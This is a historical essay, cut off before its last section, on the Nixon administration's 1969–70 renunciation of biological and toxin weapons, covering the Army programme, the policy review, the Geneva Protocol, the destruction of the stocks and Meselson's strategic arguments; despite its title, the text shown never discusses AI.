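# The 1969 US Renunciation of Biological Weapons and Its Bearing on Frontier AI

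## The American biological weapons programme and the pressures on it by 1969

On 25 November 1969 Richard Nixon, ten months into his presidency, announced that the United States would give up biological weapons. In his written *Statement on Chemical and Biological Defense Policies and Programs* (1969) he renounced "lethal biological agents and weapons, and all other methods of biological warfare", limited future research to defence, and said he had asked the Defense Department how to dispose of existing stocks. He acted unilaterally, without requiring the Soviet Union or anyone else to do the same. On 14 February 1970 the White House extended the renunciation to toxins.

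### Biological, chemical and toxin weapons

A biological weapon spreads living microorganisms to cause disease in people, animals or crops, while a chemical weapon poisons its victims. Toxins are hard to classify as either. Living organisms produce them, but they are poisons and are not alive, so they cannot multiply in a victim or spread to another.

*US Policy on Chemical and Biological Warfare and Agents* (1969), the Interdepartmental Political-Military Group's review for the National Security Council, is the fullest official account of the differences between biological and chemical agents. The report points out that biological agents need time to incubate, so they are a poor choice when a commander wants a quick result. But a small quantity could infect hundreds of square miles, and with some agents the disease could spread beyond the people first infected. Most chemical agents work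 fast, but an attacker needs far more of them.

The group also sorted agents by what their users intend. Lethal agents are meant to kill, while incapacitating agents are meant to make people ill for a time without lasting injury. The group conceded that an enemy under attack might see no clear difference between the two. It classed tear gas and similar riot control agents separately, along with chemical herbicides, and governments disagreed about whether either counted as a chemical weapon.

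People commonly called all of this "CBW", for chemical and biological warfare. Nixon's first instruction in *National Security Decision Memorandum 35* (1969), the secret order that told the departments what he had decided, was to stop using the joint term.

### The arsenal

The programme began in 1942. According to the US Army's history, *US Army Activity in the U.S. Biological Warfare Programs* (1977), Secretary of War Henry Stimson told President Roosevelt that April that biological warfare was "dirty business" but that the country had to be prepared for it. Construction of a research centre began in 1943 at Camp Detrick, later Fort Detrick, in Frederick, Maryland. Dugway Proving Ground in Utah became the main site for field tests. A wartime factory in Indiana shut down before it produced any infectious agent, and the United States had no large production plant until the Korean War, when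 the Army built one at Pine Bluff Arsenal in Arkansas for about $90 million. The plant began operating in 1954.

*Biological warfare* (2000), Jonathan Tucker's review of Ed Regis's popular history of the programme, lists the agents the Army held by the late 1960s. They included two lethal microorganisms (the bacteria that cause anthrax and tularemia) and three incapacitating ones (the agents of brucellosis, Q fever and Venezuelan equine encephalitis). The Army also held two toxins, botulinum to kill and a staphylococcal toxin to incapacitate, and plant diseases for use against wheat and rice. It had several incapacitating agents because defence planners had begun, around 1960, to look for weapons that could decide small wars with few deaths. According to the US Army, they shifted the biological programme towards that aim.

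Accounts of the arsenal's size differ. Tucker called it "large and sophisticated" and wrote of large volumes of agent in filled munitions at Pine Bluff. The Interdepartmental Political-Military Group reported no large inventory of dried agent for use against people, eight spray devices for aircraft, no missiles that could carry biological agents, and small quantities in devices for special operations. Both accounts can be true, because the group's remark about inventory covered only dried agent. But the group was writing while the weapons still existed, and its account does not describe a force ready to fight a large biological war.

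The budget fits that reading. The biological programme cost $36.4 million a year: $29.4 million for research, development and testing, $5.5 million for running the production plant, and $1.5 million for replenishing the stocks. Replenishment had stopped in August 1969, pending the outcome of the review. By comparison, the United States owned about 30,000 tons of chemical agents, and the proposed chemical budget for the 1970 fiscal year was $172 million.

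Part of the research examined how vulnerable the United States itself was. In 1948 a Defense Department committee warned that the country was particularly susceptible to covert biological attack, and the Army responded with open-air trials that used bacteria its experts considered harmless in place of real agents. It held these trials in San Francisco Bay in September 1950 and in the New York subway in June 1966, among other places. The Army also tested live agents far out at sea. Tucker described a series of 1964 trials in the Pacific that used caged monkeys as targets, and concluded from the results that an attack on a whole city was feasible. The trials in American cities became public only in the 1970s, so they played no part in the outcry of 1969.

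### An unclear doctrine

American policy is often summarised as retaliation in kind, or answering an attack with the same class of weapon the attacker used, and this is roughly accurate for the first fourteen years. Roosevelt promised in June 1943 that the United States would not use "poisonous or noxious gases" unless its enemies did so first, and Truman approved the same retaliation-only policy in February 1950. No official ever defined Roosevelt's phrase, and his promise was still the only public statement of policy by any president when the Interdepartmental Political-Military Group reported in 1969. On a strict reading, no president had told the public when the United States would use biological weapons.

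In private, the United States had become ready to use chemical and biological weapons first, even if officials did not describe the policy that way. Early in 1956 Marshal Zhukov, the Soviet defence minister, told a Communist Party congress that these weapons would be used for mass destruction in future wars. According to the US Army, his speech led to a new policy, which President Eisenhower approved that March. The United States would be prepared to use the weapons in a general war wherever they made its forces more effective, and the President would decide when. Two years later the government extended the policy to limited wars.

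The government rescinded the governing document in January 1963, and the group found no later presidential directive replacing it. In 1966 the Secretary of Defense proposed a new formula to the Secretary of State, under which the President did not expect to authorise lethal agents before another nation had used them, but might authorise incapacitating ones "in certain situations of national urgency". By 1969 the group could find no document that set out national policy comprehensively. It found a Defense Department rule that reserved the decision to the President, but no standing presidential order that did so.

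Nixon emphasised this disorder. He said in his written statement that objectives and policies had been "unclear" and that there had been no comprehensive study for more than fifteen years. In *Remarks Announcing Decisions on Chemical and Biological Defense Policies and Programs* (1969), delivered the same morning, he recalled that the subject had been "really considered taboo" on Eisenhower's National Security Council, where he had sat as Vice President. His complaint about unclear policy was fair, but the other two are hard to reconcile with the Army's record that the same council examined the policy in 1955, reversed it in 1956 and confirmed it in 1959 and 1960.

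### The Geneva Protocol

The only treaty in the field was the Geneva Protocol of 1925, which prohibits the use in war of poison gas and "bacteriological methods of warfare" but allows states to develop, make and store both. According to the U.S. Department of State's history of the treaty, American diplomats started the process by seeking a ban at Geneva on exporting gas for war. The French suggested a ban on use instead, and the Poles had bacteria added. Thirty-nine governments attached reservations that freed them from the ban towards states outside the treaty or an enemy that broke it first, so for them it amounted to a promise of no first use.

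The United States signed the Geneva Protocol but did not then ratify it. In 1922 the Senate had unanimously approved a similar ban on gas, in a treaty that never took effect because France would not ratify it. The Senate's Foreign Relations Committee reported favourably on the Protocol in 1926, but by then its opponents had organised. A treaty history published by the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) attributes the failure to strong lobbying by the Army's Chemical Warfare Service and the chemical industry. According to the encyclopedia entry *Geneva Protocol on Chemical Warfare*, they argued that no ban would hold and that possessing chemical weapons was the best deterrent. The Protocol was returned to President Truman in 1947 without a Senate vote, according to a 1970 State Department memorandum.

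The Soviet Union next tried to revive the question in 1952, while the Communist side was accusing the United States of waging germ warfare in Korea. It asked the Security Council to call on every member of the United Nations to ratify the Geneva Protocol. The American government refused because, the State Department writes, it would not at that time agree to prohibit the use of any weapon of mass destruction without a disarmament agreement that had effective safeguards. In 1969 Nixon waived that condition for biological weapons.

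By November 1969 the Protocol had 84 parties, including the Soviet Union and Communist China, and the United States and Japan were the only major states that were not among them. The obstacle to US ratification was now the Vietnam War. State Department lawyers held that the Protocol's principles had become customary law, binding even on countries that had never ratified it, and that tear gas was lawful in war only for humanitarian purposes. The Defense Department rejected both points. *The 1925 Geneva Protocol* (2025), a chapter in a volume on fifty years of the Biological Weapons Convention, reports that most countries and legal scholars now regard the Protocol as customary law. The United States ratified it in 1975.

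Ratification alone would not have required the Army to give up any weapons. The Interdepartmental Political-Military Group noted that the United States could join and still develop, produce and stockpile whatever it thought necessary.

### What brought the subject into public view

In March 1968 an open-air test of nerve agent at Dugway went wrong and killed sheep grazing beyond the test site. Tucker puts the number at 3,000, while other accounts put it above 6,000. The accident became the best-known episode in the controversy, and people have often counted it among the causes of the renunciation, but Tucker objects that the agent was chemical rather than biological.

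Congress was slower to take an interest. On 4 February 1969 Richard McCarthy, a Democratic congressman from Buffalo, New York, watched an item on chemical weapons on the NBC television programme *First Tuesday*. Richard Guthrie's *A Chronology of Events Relating to Chemical & Biological Warfare* (2007), a working draft, records what followed. McCarthy later said the broadcast had shown him how little Congress knew, and he began questioning the administration. In April a New York Times editorial took up his questions and complained that since 1964 nobody had been able to work out what the government was spending on these weapons, because it scattered the money through the defence budget under uninformative headings. McCarthy and his co-sponsors also introduced resolutions asking the President to send the 1925 Geneva Protocol back to the Senate and calling that an opportunity for a comprehensive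 review of policy. The House Committee on Foreign Affairs collected them in *Text of Identical Resolutions on Geneva Protocol of 1925*.

Disposing of old munitions was another problem. The Army had sunk chemical weapons at sea before, and it planned to carry 27,000 tons of poison gas across the country by rail and dump it off the East Coast. In May 1969 it paused the plan for review by the National Academy of Sciences. The academy's panel advised the Army in June to destroy the gas where it was stored if possible, and the Defense Department agreed. Within weeks, nerve agent leaked at an American depot on Okinawa, a Japanese island then under American administration. The public learned that the United States kept chemical weapons there, and the government decided to remove them.

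Vietnam was the longest-running of these troubles and the one that did the most damage abroad. American forces had used herbicides operationally since 1963 and the tear gas CS since 1965. Bulk procurement of CS, mainly for South Vietnam, reached four million pounds in fiscal year 1969. Commanders valued CS because it drove enemy soldiers out of bunkers that American troops would otherwise have had to destroy with explosives, and because it could spare civilians caught among the fighters. Critics answered that troops who gas a bunker and then shoot the people who run out are using gas to kill. The State Department's lawyers accepted the core of that objection, writing that nobody could call such use humanitarian.

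The criticism had reached the United Nations by 1966, when Hungary charged the United States with violating the Protocol, and it continued after Nixon's announcement. On 16 December 1969 the General Assembly condemned the use of any chemical or biological agent in international armed conflict as contrary to international law. The vote was 80 to 3, with 36 abstentions. Only Australia and Portugal joined the United States in voting against the resolution.

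On 30 April 1969, Secretary of Defense Melvin Laird wrote to Henry Kissinger, the President's national security adviser, to warn that the administration would face growing criticism over these programmes. A formal policy review began four weeks later.

Almost everything on this list concerned chemicals. Nerve agent killed the sheep and leaked on Okinawa, the cargo to be dumped at sea was poison gas, and the dispute over Vietnam was about tear gas and herbicides. Biological weapons were implicated mostly by association. Scientists at Fort Detrick had done the technical work on herbicides because the plant specialists were there, and the US Army acknowledged that this caused confusion. North Vietnam later accused the United States of biological warfare as well. Yet Nixon gave up biological weapons entirely and kept the chemical stockpile for use if an enemy used chemical weapons first. His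 written statement did not mention tear gas or herbicides.

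## How the decision was made and what it covered, 1969 to 1972

### The review

Kissinger's staff welcomed Laird's request. Within a week, Morton Halperin, a staff member, sent Kissinger a draft reply and added that he too wanted an early study. On 9 May 1969 Kissinger told Laird that a study would begin soon, and on 28 May he ordered it in National Security Study Memorandum 59 (NSSM 59). According to Wampler's *The Nixon Administration's Decision to End U.S. Biological Warfare Programs* (2001), a collection of declassified papers with commentary, Kissinger asked about the threat from other countries' weapons, the usefulness of America's own, how the services planned to use, test and store them, and the aims of the research. He also wanted advice on distinguishing lethal from non-lethal agents and on ratifying the Geneva Protocol. The order went to the State and Defense departments, the CIA,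 the President's science adviser and the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency. The Interdepartmental Political-Military Group, under Ronald Spiers of the State Department, had to combine their answers into a single paper.

Laird's own department delayed the work. Its offices wrote papers that contradicted each other, and Laird withdrew one of them. In a memorandum, he told an assistant secretary, Warren Nutter, to consult him while the department's papers on key questions were still in draft, and added by hand, "As you know I requested this study." The memorandum is included in the State Department's *Chemical and Biological Warfare; Geneva Protocol; Biological Weapons Convention*, an official list of the main records. In September Spiers and Halperin both told Kissinger that the Pentagon was late, and Kissinger moved the deadline to 5 October.

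Laird halted production in August, before the result came in. At a staff meeting that summer, he also told his officials to stop using the term "CBW" because it lumped two separate programmes together. Nixon's November order opened with the same instruction.

Others were impatient too. Charles Yost, the ambassador to the United Nations, warned Kissinger that his delegation would face considerable difficulty if the American position stayed unsettled. On 22 October Lee DuBridge, the President's science adviser, sent Kissinger the science advisory panel's recommendation that the United States give up offensive biological weapons and destroy its stocks. He also urged Kissinger to finish the review quickly.

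### Where defensive research ends

On 30 October 1969 the Review Group, a committee of senior officials under Kissinger that prepared questions for the National Security Council, met for ninety minutes. According to the minutes (National Security Council, *NSC Review Group Meeting*, 1969), Kissinger presented three choices on biological weapons: keep a full capability that included lethal agents, keep only incapacitating agents, or keep only research. Rear Admiral Frank Vannoy, representing the Joint Chiefs, confirmed that they wanted the full capability, but nobody else at the meeting argued for it.

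The harder discussion was about research. Richard Pedersen of the State Department asked whether officials could separate offensive from defensive research. Vannoy said the United States would need offensive weapons to test its defences. Kissinger asked whether defensive research alone was therefore pointless, and Vannoy agreed that it was. Nutter thought the two kinds of research were hard to separate.

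Two officials tried to draw a line between defensive and offensive programmes, and both put it at manufacture. Edward Proctor of the CIA said that a defensive programme would not prepare for mass production. Vincent McRae of the science adviser's office said it would leave out engineering development, the work that lets a country start producing quickly. By this test, a defensive laboratory could study the same organisms as an offensive one, provided nobody was also working out how to mass-produce them.

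Kissinger then asked whether the United States could do offensive research for defensive purposes and still comply with a treaty Britain had proposed. Spiers said no. Vannoy added that without on-site inspection the United States could not tell whether another country could produce biological weapons, and Proctor agreed. A rival would have had the same trouble checking on the United States.

The group also considered how quickly the country could resume producing biological weapons if it stopped. Spiers estimated that going from research to production would take two to three years, starting from scratch. Pedersen wondered whether using commercial drug plants could shorten that in wartime. Vannoy conceded that it might, but he thought building the means to package and deliver an agent would be as difficult as producing it.

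The Interdepartmental Political-Military Group revised its paper after the meeting. The new version defined defensive research as basic and exploratory work on all aspects of biological warfare, along with work on warning devices, medical treatment and prevention. It defined offensive research as work on mass production and on turning agents into weapons. The group agreed that even a purely defensive programme would need some offensive research. It listed three disadvantages of going purely defensive. The United States would be less able to use biological agents, it might have to dispose of some material and facilities and lose expertise, and it would run a greater risk of technological surprise, meaning that a rival might discover a weapon the country had not prepared a defence against.

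On 17 November Kissinger sent Nixon a separate paper on the issues for decision. By splitting research in two, he turned the three choices into four:

- keep both lethal and incapacitating biological weapons;
- keep incapacitating weapons only;
- keep only research, for both offensive and defensive purposes;
- keep only research for defence and for protection against technological surprise.

No agency proposed stopping research altogether, and every agency except the Joint Chiefs supported purely defensive research. Kissinger recommended it as well, with "only enough offensive research and development to protect against technological surprise". That evening Laird telephoned Kissinger to complain that the review had overlooked public affairs. He said people could support biological research, but nobody could support biological warfare.

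### The meeting of 18 November

The National Security Council met in the Cabinet Room from 3:44 to 5:27 the next afternoon. *U.S. Chemical and Biological Warfare Policy* (Mauroni, 2014), a documentary collection for the US Air Force, reprints the minutes. Nixon opened by calling the subject difficult and unpleasant and one "about which we have little real knowledge". Richard Helms, the Director of Central Intelligence, began his prepared text by admitting that the government knew very little about Soviet capabilities and intentions in chemical or biological warfare.

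General Earle Wheeler, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, spoke next and spent most of his time on chemical weapons. On biological weapons, he presented the Joint Chiefs' agreed position that the United States should keep its existing stockpile and the option of making more, because the programme was cheap and might be needed for a response. He said the plant at Pine Bluff could start production within thirty days, but if the government closed it, reopening would take two to three years.

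Wheeler, who was defending the arsenal, also told the National Security Council that the biological stockpiles came to pounds, not tons. That cannot have included the crop diseases, because a staff summary the council had used in October put the yearly replenishment of wheat rust alone at 16 tons, at a cost of $800,000. His description is more plausible for weapons against people.

DuBridge questioned whether the United States could retaliate usefully with weapons that take so long to act. Nixon asked whether the British proposal would allow defensive research, and Secretary of State William Rogers thought the language was flexible enough. Wheeler then gave way, before Laird had spoken. "We don't feel as strongly about BW as about CW," he said, and he asked only for a minimal defensive research programme. The minutes record neither a reason for the change nor anyone pressing him.

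When Laird spoke, he proposed that the United States renounce biological warfare and continue immunisation and research. He told the council that biological weapons had no deterrent value but chemical weapons did, and that people who opposed biological weapons would go on to oppose chemical weapons unless the government separated the two. Rogers remarked that there was not really much disagreement.

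He was right about biological weapons. The agencies had been nearly unanimous since October, and after Wheeler conceded, no disagreement remained. The council spent much of its remaining time on tear gas, the Geneva Protocol and how to present the decision. Kissinger suggested that Nixon reflect for a day. Nixon wanted a simple statement ready within 48 hours and released that Sunday, but Rogers objected to acting while the Japanese prime minister was in Washington for talks.

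### What Nixon announced and what he ordered

Nixon made the announcement on Tuesday 25 November, and the better evidence places it at the White House. The State Department's editors, whose notes Mauroni reprinted, recorded that Nixon and his senior advisers explained the decisions to members of Congress at a breakfast there, and that Nixon then spoke to the press. The editors cited the Joint Chiefs' file on the President's meetings and the published presidential papers. Wampler placed the announcement at Fort Detrick, relying on *Germs*, a book by three New York Times journalists. Wampler also wrote, incorrectly, that Nixon ended the offensive chemical programme.

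Nixon's written statement and his secret order, National Security Decision Memorandum 35 (NSDM 35), both renounced the *use* of biological weapons, which is narrower than people usually remember. Possession ended only through his further instructions on defensive research and on disposing of the stocks.

Nixon publicly limited biological research to "defensive measures such as immunization and safety measures". The version of the National Security Council order sent to the departments added that this limit did not rule out research into the offensive aspects of biological agents "necessary to determine what defensive measures are required". This addition, which Nixon left out of his statement, expressed the compromise of 30 October.

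The clause is easy to defend, because nobody can design a vaccine or a detector without knowing what it has to work against, and every agency in the review had accepted this. It is also very loose, because Nixon did not limit how much agent a defensive programme could make or say who would judge what was necessary. The main check was a yearly review by the Under Secretaries Committee, a group of senior officials from the departments concerned, which reported to him.

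The meaning of the new policy was unclear for some time, even inside the White House. In July 1970 Michael Guhin of Kissinger's staff advised a review of whether the defensive programme needed any secret research. He cited some of Kissinger's own statements as evidence of the confusion, and he had no information on the Defense Department's view. The first annual review identified only one kind of work that might need secrecy, on the characteristics of warning systems, because an enemy who knew them could evade American defences.

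NSDM 35 kept the chemical weapons programme to deter other countries from using such weapons and to retaliate if deterrence failed. Existing overseas stocks could stay where they were, except on Okinawa, so the stockpile in West Germany remained. Nixon repeated the American promise not to use lethal chemicals first, extended it to incapacitating ones, and said he would send the Geneva Protocol to the Senate. The secret order explicitly exempted tear gas and herbicides from the no-first-use promise.

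The policy therefore bound the United States much less on chemical weapons than on biological ones. A promise not to use a weapon first is easy to break if the weapon is still in the depot. At the October meeting Kissinger had assumed that nobody would mind making that promise about chemicals "since we could always change our mind". A later president could also reverse the decision on biological weapons, since it was an executive order and not a law or a treaty. But once the stocks and the plant were gone, he would have needed two or three years to act on the reversal, by the officials' own estimate.

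On 9 December 1969, Laird sent a memorandum around the government explaining why officials should speak only of "chemical warfare" and "biological research". "We do not have a biological warfare capability," he wrote. But the United States still had all of its biological weapons at the time, and the Defense Department had not yet produced a plan for destroying them.

### The toxin gap

Neither the statement nor NSDM 35 mentioned toxins. The reviewing officials had apparently treated them as part of the biological arsenal without asking whether they belonged there. Mauroni thought that the incapacitating biological agents in the November options paper were probably the brucellosis bacterium and the staphylococcal toxin. If he was right, the interdepartmental group had classed a nonliving poison as a biological agent. The New York Times soon reported a dispute between agencies over whether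 toxins were biological weapons, which Nixon had just given up, or chemical weapons, which he had kept.

The toxin stocks were small. In a memorandum of 18 December, Guhin told Kissinger that they consisted of 23,000 cartridges containing botulinum toxin, a few hundred pounds of staphylococcal toxin, and very small research quantities of shellfish poison and snake venom. Even the Joint Chiefs thought that only the staphylococcal toxin deserved further research. Guhin recommended that the government define toxins as chemicals and then decide whether they were useful as chemical weapons. DuBridge agreed with the definition four days later, because he distinguished biological agents by their ability to multiply.

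On 31 December Kissinger ordered a second review, National Security Study Memorandum 85, with a deadline of 16 January. The Interdepartmental Political-Military Group presented three options. The first would allow the United States to research, produce and stockpile all toxins. The second would allow this only for toxins that chemists could synthesise, and would allow only defensive research on those that had to come from bacteria. The third would allow only defensive research on any toxin.

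When the Review Group met on 29 January 1970, Kissinger began by asking what a toxin was. A State Department officer said it was a chemical that living organisms also manufacture. Kissinger asked how it differed from nerve gas, then asked for a definition of disease. McRae defined disease as the introduction of foreign matter into the body, and Kissinger pointed out that nerve gas and mustard gas were foreign matter too. Mauroni, a former Army chemical officer, found it amazing that the science adviser's office could not give a better answer.

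Kissinger was right to press the point, because toxins resembled the chemical weapons Nixon had kept in their effects and the biological weapons he had renounced in their origin. Kissinger then asked whether another country could tell a defensive toxin programme from a full one. Vannoy said it could not without fairly complete inspection, and McRae agreed that it would be difficult.

The Defense Department was divided. The Joint Chiefs wanted to keep the right to develop and stockpile toxins however they were made. Laird's position, which his deputy David Packard set out on 12 February, was closer to the middle option. Packard admitted that the United States could not yet produce toxins by chemical means and supported research to find a way.

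Nixon chose to allow only defensive research on toxins, and the White House announced the decision two days after Packard wrote. The formal order, National Security Decision Memorandum 44, followed on 20 February. In it Nixon renounced stockpiling toxins, producing them for military operations and using them in retaliation, whether made by a biological process or by chemical synthesis.

Both options for keeping toxins had drawbacks. Keeping all toxins would have meant growing bacteria in bulk to fill weapons, three months after Nixon had renounced biological warfare for the United States. Keeping only synthetic toxins would have given the armed forces nothing they could use at the time, and foreign governments would have had to trust that no bacteria were involved. The Joint Chiefs themselves judged that giving up all toxins would be only a slight military loss.

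The complete ban also made the argument over definitions unnecessary. Most of the officials who took part had concluded that toxins were chemicals, and the United States would have kept them if Nixon had simply applied that definition. He did not overrule the officials, but he gave up toxins anyway.

### Destroying the stocks

DuBridge worried that people would not believe the promise. In October he had warned Kissinger of a "large reservoir of skepticism, cynicism, and incredulity" about American policy on these weapons, and in December he asked the administration to publicise the destruction of the stocks.

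Laird did not send Nixon the plan until 6 July 1970, more than seven months after the announcement. The stocks the Army was to destroy included 220 pounds of anthrax. Laird intended to cut biological research from about $20 million a year to $10 million. He no longer needed the Army's laboratories at Fort Detrick or the production plant at Pine Bluff, and he proposed to hand them over to the Department of Health, Education, and Welfare.

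Congress had meanwhile passed its own restrictions. The *Annual Review of US Chemical Warfare and Biological Research Programs* (1970), the first of the yearly reviews Nixon had ordered, lists a law approved on 19 November 1969, the day after the National Security Council met. The law restricted the transport, open-air testing, procurement and disposal of lethal chemical agents and of any biological warfare agent. Congress tightened it in October 1970. Because these restrictions were statute, a president could not lift them by changing his policy, as he could with Nixon's orders.

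The Army destroyed the stocks in 1971 and 1972. Tucker wrote in Issues in Science and Technology that the United States destroyed its entire stockpile over the three years after the announcement, which fits those dates if he was counting from November 1969. The United States therefore still had biological weapons for well over a year after promising never to use them.

### What the CIA kept

Tucker's word "entire" is accurate only for the military stockpile. The CIA had worked with Fort Detrick since 1952 on biological agents and toxins for secret operations, including plans to assassinate foreign leaders such as Fidel Castro. In September 1975 a Senate committee investigating the intelligence agencies, led by Frank Church, held three days of public hearings on what had become of this material, some of which the CIA had kept.

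According to Wampler, the store included 100 grams of anthrax, the smallpox virus, Venezuelan equine encephalomyelitis virus, salmonella and the bacterium that produces botulinum toxin. The committee's exhibits also listed shellfish toxin. Wampler wrote that the agents could have sickened or killed millions of people. That can only be a count of possible doses, and getting a dose from a vial into someone's lungs is difficult. The anthrax was about a thousandth of what the Army had held. That was too little for military use but plenty for a killing or a small covert attack, and Nixon had made no exception for either.

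The wording of the orders may have made the lapse easier. Nixon limited all US biological programmes to defensive research, and this bound the CIA. But he assigned disposal of the stocks to the Secretary of Defense alone. On biological weapons, NSDM 35 assigned the Director of Central Intelligence only the task of monitoring other countries. Helms, who was director in 1969, had briefed the council on 18 November, and NSDM 35 was addressed to him. The Church committee questioned him as a witness in 1975.

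## The view that the United States was safer without biological weapons whatever others did

In the summer of 1969, the science advisory panel finished its study and recommended that the United States stop buying material for offensive biological warfare and never build new stocks after destroying the old ones. DuBridge passed on this advice in a memorandum, and according to Wampler's summary of it, none of the advice depended on what the Soviet Union did. When Laird proposed renunciation in November, he did not make it conditional on Soviet actions either.

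The case for acting alone rests on the claims that biological weapons did little for a country that already had nuclear weapons and that they might greatly help its weaker enemies. If both are true, the United States gained by giving up its biological weapons even if the Soviet Union kept its own.

Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist, argued at length that the United States was safer without biological weapons, whatever others did. He had spent the summer of 1963 at the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, where he read classified files and visited Fort Detrick, and had stayed on as a consultant. He was a former Harvard colleague of Kissinger's and, according to Wampler, gave him studies on the weapons' high risk and limited usefulness. On 30 April 1969, the day Laird wrote to Kissinger to ask for a review, Meselson testified to senators in closed session. The transcript, the Senate Foreign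 Relations Committee's *Chemical and Biological Warfare* (1969), came out in June with the sensitive passages removed.

### Little use to a nuclear power

Meselson first pointed out that a biological agent takes between one day and a few days to make anyone ill, whereas the nerve gas sarin kills within seconds. Planners therefore thought of biological weapons mainly for strategic attacks on large areas.

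Meselson thought the delay was even worse for the attacker there. A country would know something was wrong days before its people began to die, and in that time, he told the senators, "we could fire all the missiles we have". This assumes that the victim would notice the attack. The Interdepartmental Political-Military Group reported that no system for detecting biological agents was in service or in prospect, and that no nation was known to have solved the problem. But Meselson's argument did not depend on early warning, because germs do not damage missiles and the survivors could still launch them after the casualties had begun.

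Meselson next argued that biological weapons were unreliable. An attacker would usually release a fine mist upwind of the target. The particles have to lodge deep in the lungs, and a well-fitting gas mask gives good protection to anyone with enough warning to put it on. Weather affects the cloud, some organisms die in the air, and people differ in their resistance. J. William Fulbright, the committee's chairman, asked what would happen if the United States exploded a missile warhead full of anthrax over Russia. Meselson answered that it might be highly lethal over thousands of square miles or might kill nobody.

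Fulbright suggested that engineers would surely make these weapons work as well as any others. Meselson disagreed, because the human body responds far less predictably to a microbe than to heat, blast or radiation. An attack meant to kill might kill very few people, and one meant only to make people ill might kill many. His example was Venezuelan equine encephalitis, one of the Army's incapacitating agents. Mosquitoes normally carry it to people, and doctors thought it was not fatal, but nobody could say with confidence what it would do to people who inhaled it.

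The Army was more confident, at least in its teaching material. Its unclassified field manual gave officers figures for three invented diseases. "September fever" disabled its victims for six to ten days and killed 2 to 3 per cent of them, while "Toledo infection" killed 90 to 100 per cent. One fighter aircraft spraying September fever over an area 50 kilometres by 20 would cause casualties among 25 per cent of the people there, or 50 per cent if it sprayed Toledo infection. The Army labelled the figures for instruction only, but they suggest its planners thought they could estimate results. Meselson accepted that enough research might produce biological weapons covering more ground than thermonuclear bombs of the same size. He doubted that any commander could rely on them, because a responsible officer would want information that only use in war could provide.

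*President Nixon's Decision to Renounce the U.S. Offensive Biological Weapons Program* (Tucker and Mahan, 2009) also lists the agents' short storage life among the panel's objections. Living organisms lose strength, so an army has to keep them cold and keep replacing them. Tucker's review in *Issues in Science and Technology* mentions refrigerated bunkers and vans. The cost was small by military standards, but the decay made the weapons poorly suited to being held in reserve for a war that might never come.

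The Interdepartmental Political-Military Group's first argument against keeping lethal biological agents was that the United States could not be sure of controlling the area they affected. But a footnote in its report said tests suggested that the Army could control the agents in anything smaller than a strategic attack if it left large safety zones.

Tucker and Mahan also recorded the panel's concern that an attack could leave a lasting infection in wildlife. Meselson had raised the same possibility in April. Military planners chose diseases that they believed did not pass from person to person, but he thought these might still spread that way under the unnatural conditions of an attack. A microbe might pass through exposed people, insects, birds or rodents and become more persistent, contagious and dangerous. He called even the field testing of live biological weapons a menace to the whole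 human species, a strong claim given his admission that nobody could evaluate the risk with any confidence. Nixon used a similar argument in November, when he described the consequences of biological weapons as "massive, unpredictable, and potentially uncontrollable".

Meselson's strongest argument was that biological weapons offered the United States no unique capability that might make up for these defects. A nuclear strike can both kill a population and destroy missiles on the ground, while a biological strike leaves the missiles intact. He called biological agents "ridiculous weapons" for strategic use and said it would be "absolutely lunatic" to attack a nuclear power with them. Fulbright raised their one apparent advantage, that a small weight of agent could cover a huge area. Meselson replied that thermonuclear warheads were already light and that the missile weighed far more than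 its warhead, so the weight saved hardly mattered.

The same reasoning applies to deterrence. A government planning a biological attack on the United States had to fear a nuclear reply, whether or not the Army had anthrax in storage. The Interdepartmental Political-Military Group listed this as an argument against the lethal weapons, which did "not appear necessary to deter strategic use of lethal BW". It also recorded the objection that incapacitating agents had questionable value for deterrence or retaliation. Laird had told the National Security Council much the same. His December memorandum on terminology included deterrent value and the tactics of retaliation among his reasons for separating biological weapons from chemical ones.

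Senator Stuart Symington of Missouri identified the weak point in this view when he asked how anyone would know who had fired a missile from a submarine near Hawaii, or who had spread a crop disease, if there was no loud explosion. Meselson said he did not know how to trace a missile, but that an attacker could not count on staying hidden because the United States might know or assume who was responsible. He also conceded that small biological attacks were more realistic than large ones.

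That concession limits the redundancy argument, because a threat of nuclear war is least believable against a small or anonymous attack. But an American biological arsenal would not have helped identify an anonymous attacker. It could have added to deterrence only where the United States knew who was responsible and thought a nuclear reply excessive, which is where the Joint Chiefs' argument for retaliation in kind is strongest.

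### A cheap weapon for weaker states

Senator Clifford Case of New Jersey asked whether biological weapons might be valuable to a country without nuclear weapons that wanted to deter an attack. Meselson agreed that they might, and said they held "certain advantages for poor countries, small countries", but none for nuclear powers.

A nuclear power had reason to want no country to have biological weapons. Very few countries in 1969 could afford nuclear weapons and the missiles and bombers to deliver them, and much of America's military advantage came from their high cost. The Interdepartmental Political-Military Group reported that a state with even a limited modern industry could make crude biological weapons. Much of the technology was in the open literature, some drug factories could switch to producing agents, and fairly simple weapons could deliver them. If many governments acquired a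 cheap way to kill on a large scale, the United States would lose some of its advantage over each of them, and its own biological weapons would not restore it.

For renunciation to help, though, American policy had to influence what other governments did. Meselson described two ways it could. Developing a weapon first is usually much harder than copying it, so small states' access to biological weapons would depend on what the great powers had already worked out. Secrecy would protect the results only for a time. "Great powers will probably lead the way unless they deliberately refrain from doing so," he wrote. He also thought a small state would take an extreme risk by threatening its neighbours with disease, unless the large powers had already made such threats look legitimate.

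Meselson's answer to another of Symington's questions seems to undercut this. When Symington supposed that Switzerland or Israel would know how to make a biological weapon, Meselson doubted that either could make a reliable one without a large research and testing effort. Yet a British working paper that Meselson attached to his statement warned that a state could produce the organisms quickly and cheaply in makeshift facilities.

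Both can be right, because growing a microbe is much easier than making a weapon with predictable effects. If testing is the expensive part, small states have more reason to wait for a great power to do it for them. The difficulty of making a good biological weapon therefore supports Meselson's argument for American restraint.

However, the United States had already done much of the testing. By 1969 it had worked on these weapons for 27 years and had not kept everything secret. Meselson told the senators that the 1962 edition of the Army's field manual gave detailed instructions for a biological attack, with graphs showing how many small bombs an aircraft should drop on a given area by day or night. Although Nixon could stop the Army from discovering more, he could not withdraw what it had published, so after 1969 the argument depended more on legitimacy than on technology.

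Meselson also gave a reason for choosing a total prohibition over a partial one. He quoted the economist Thomas Schelling, who had argued in *Arms and Influence* (1966) that enemies can settle on a rule of "no gas" more easily than on a rule allowing some gas in some circumstances. Each side can recognise the simple rule without negotiation, while any partial rule invites dispute about its limits. Schelling was writing about use in war, but his point applies at least as well to possession. If the United States had kept only its incapacitating agents, which was one of Kissinger's options, other governments would have had to take its word for what the munitions contained.

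### The signal to other governments

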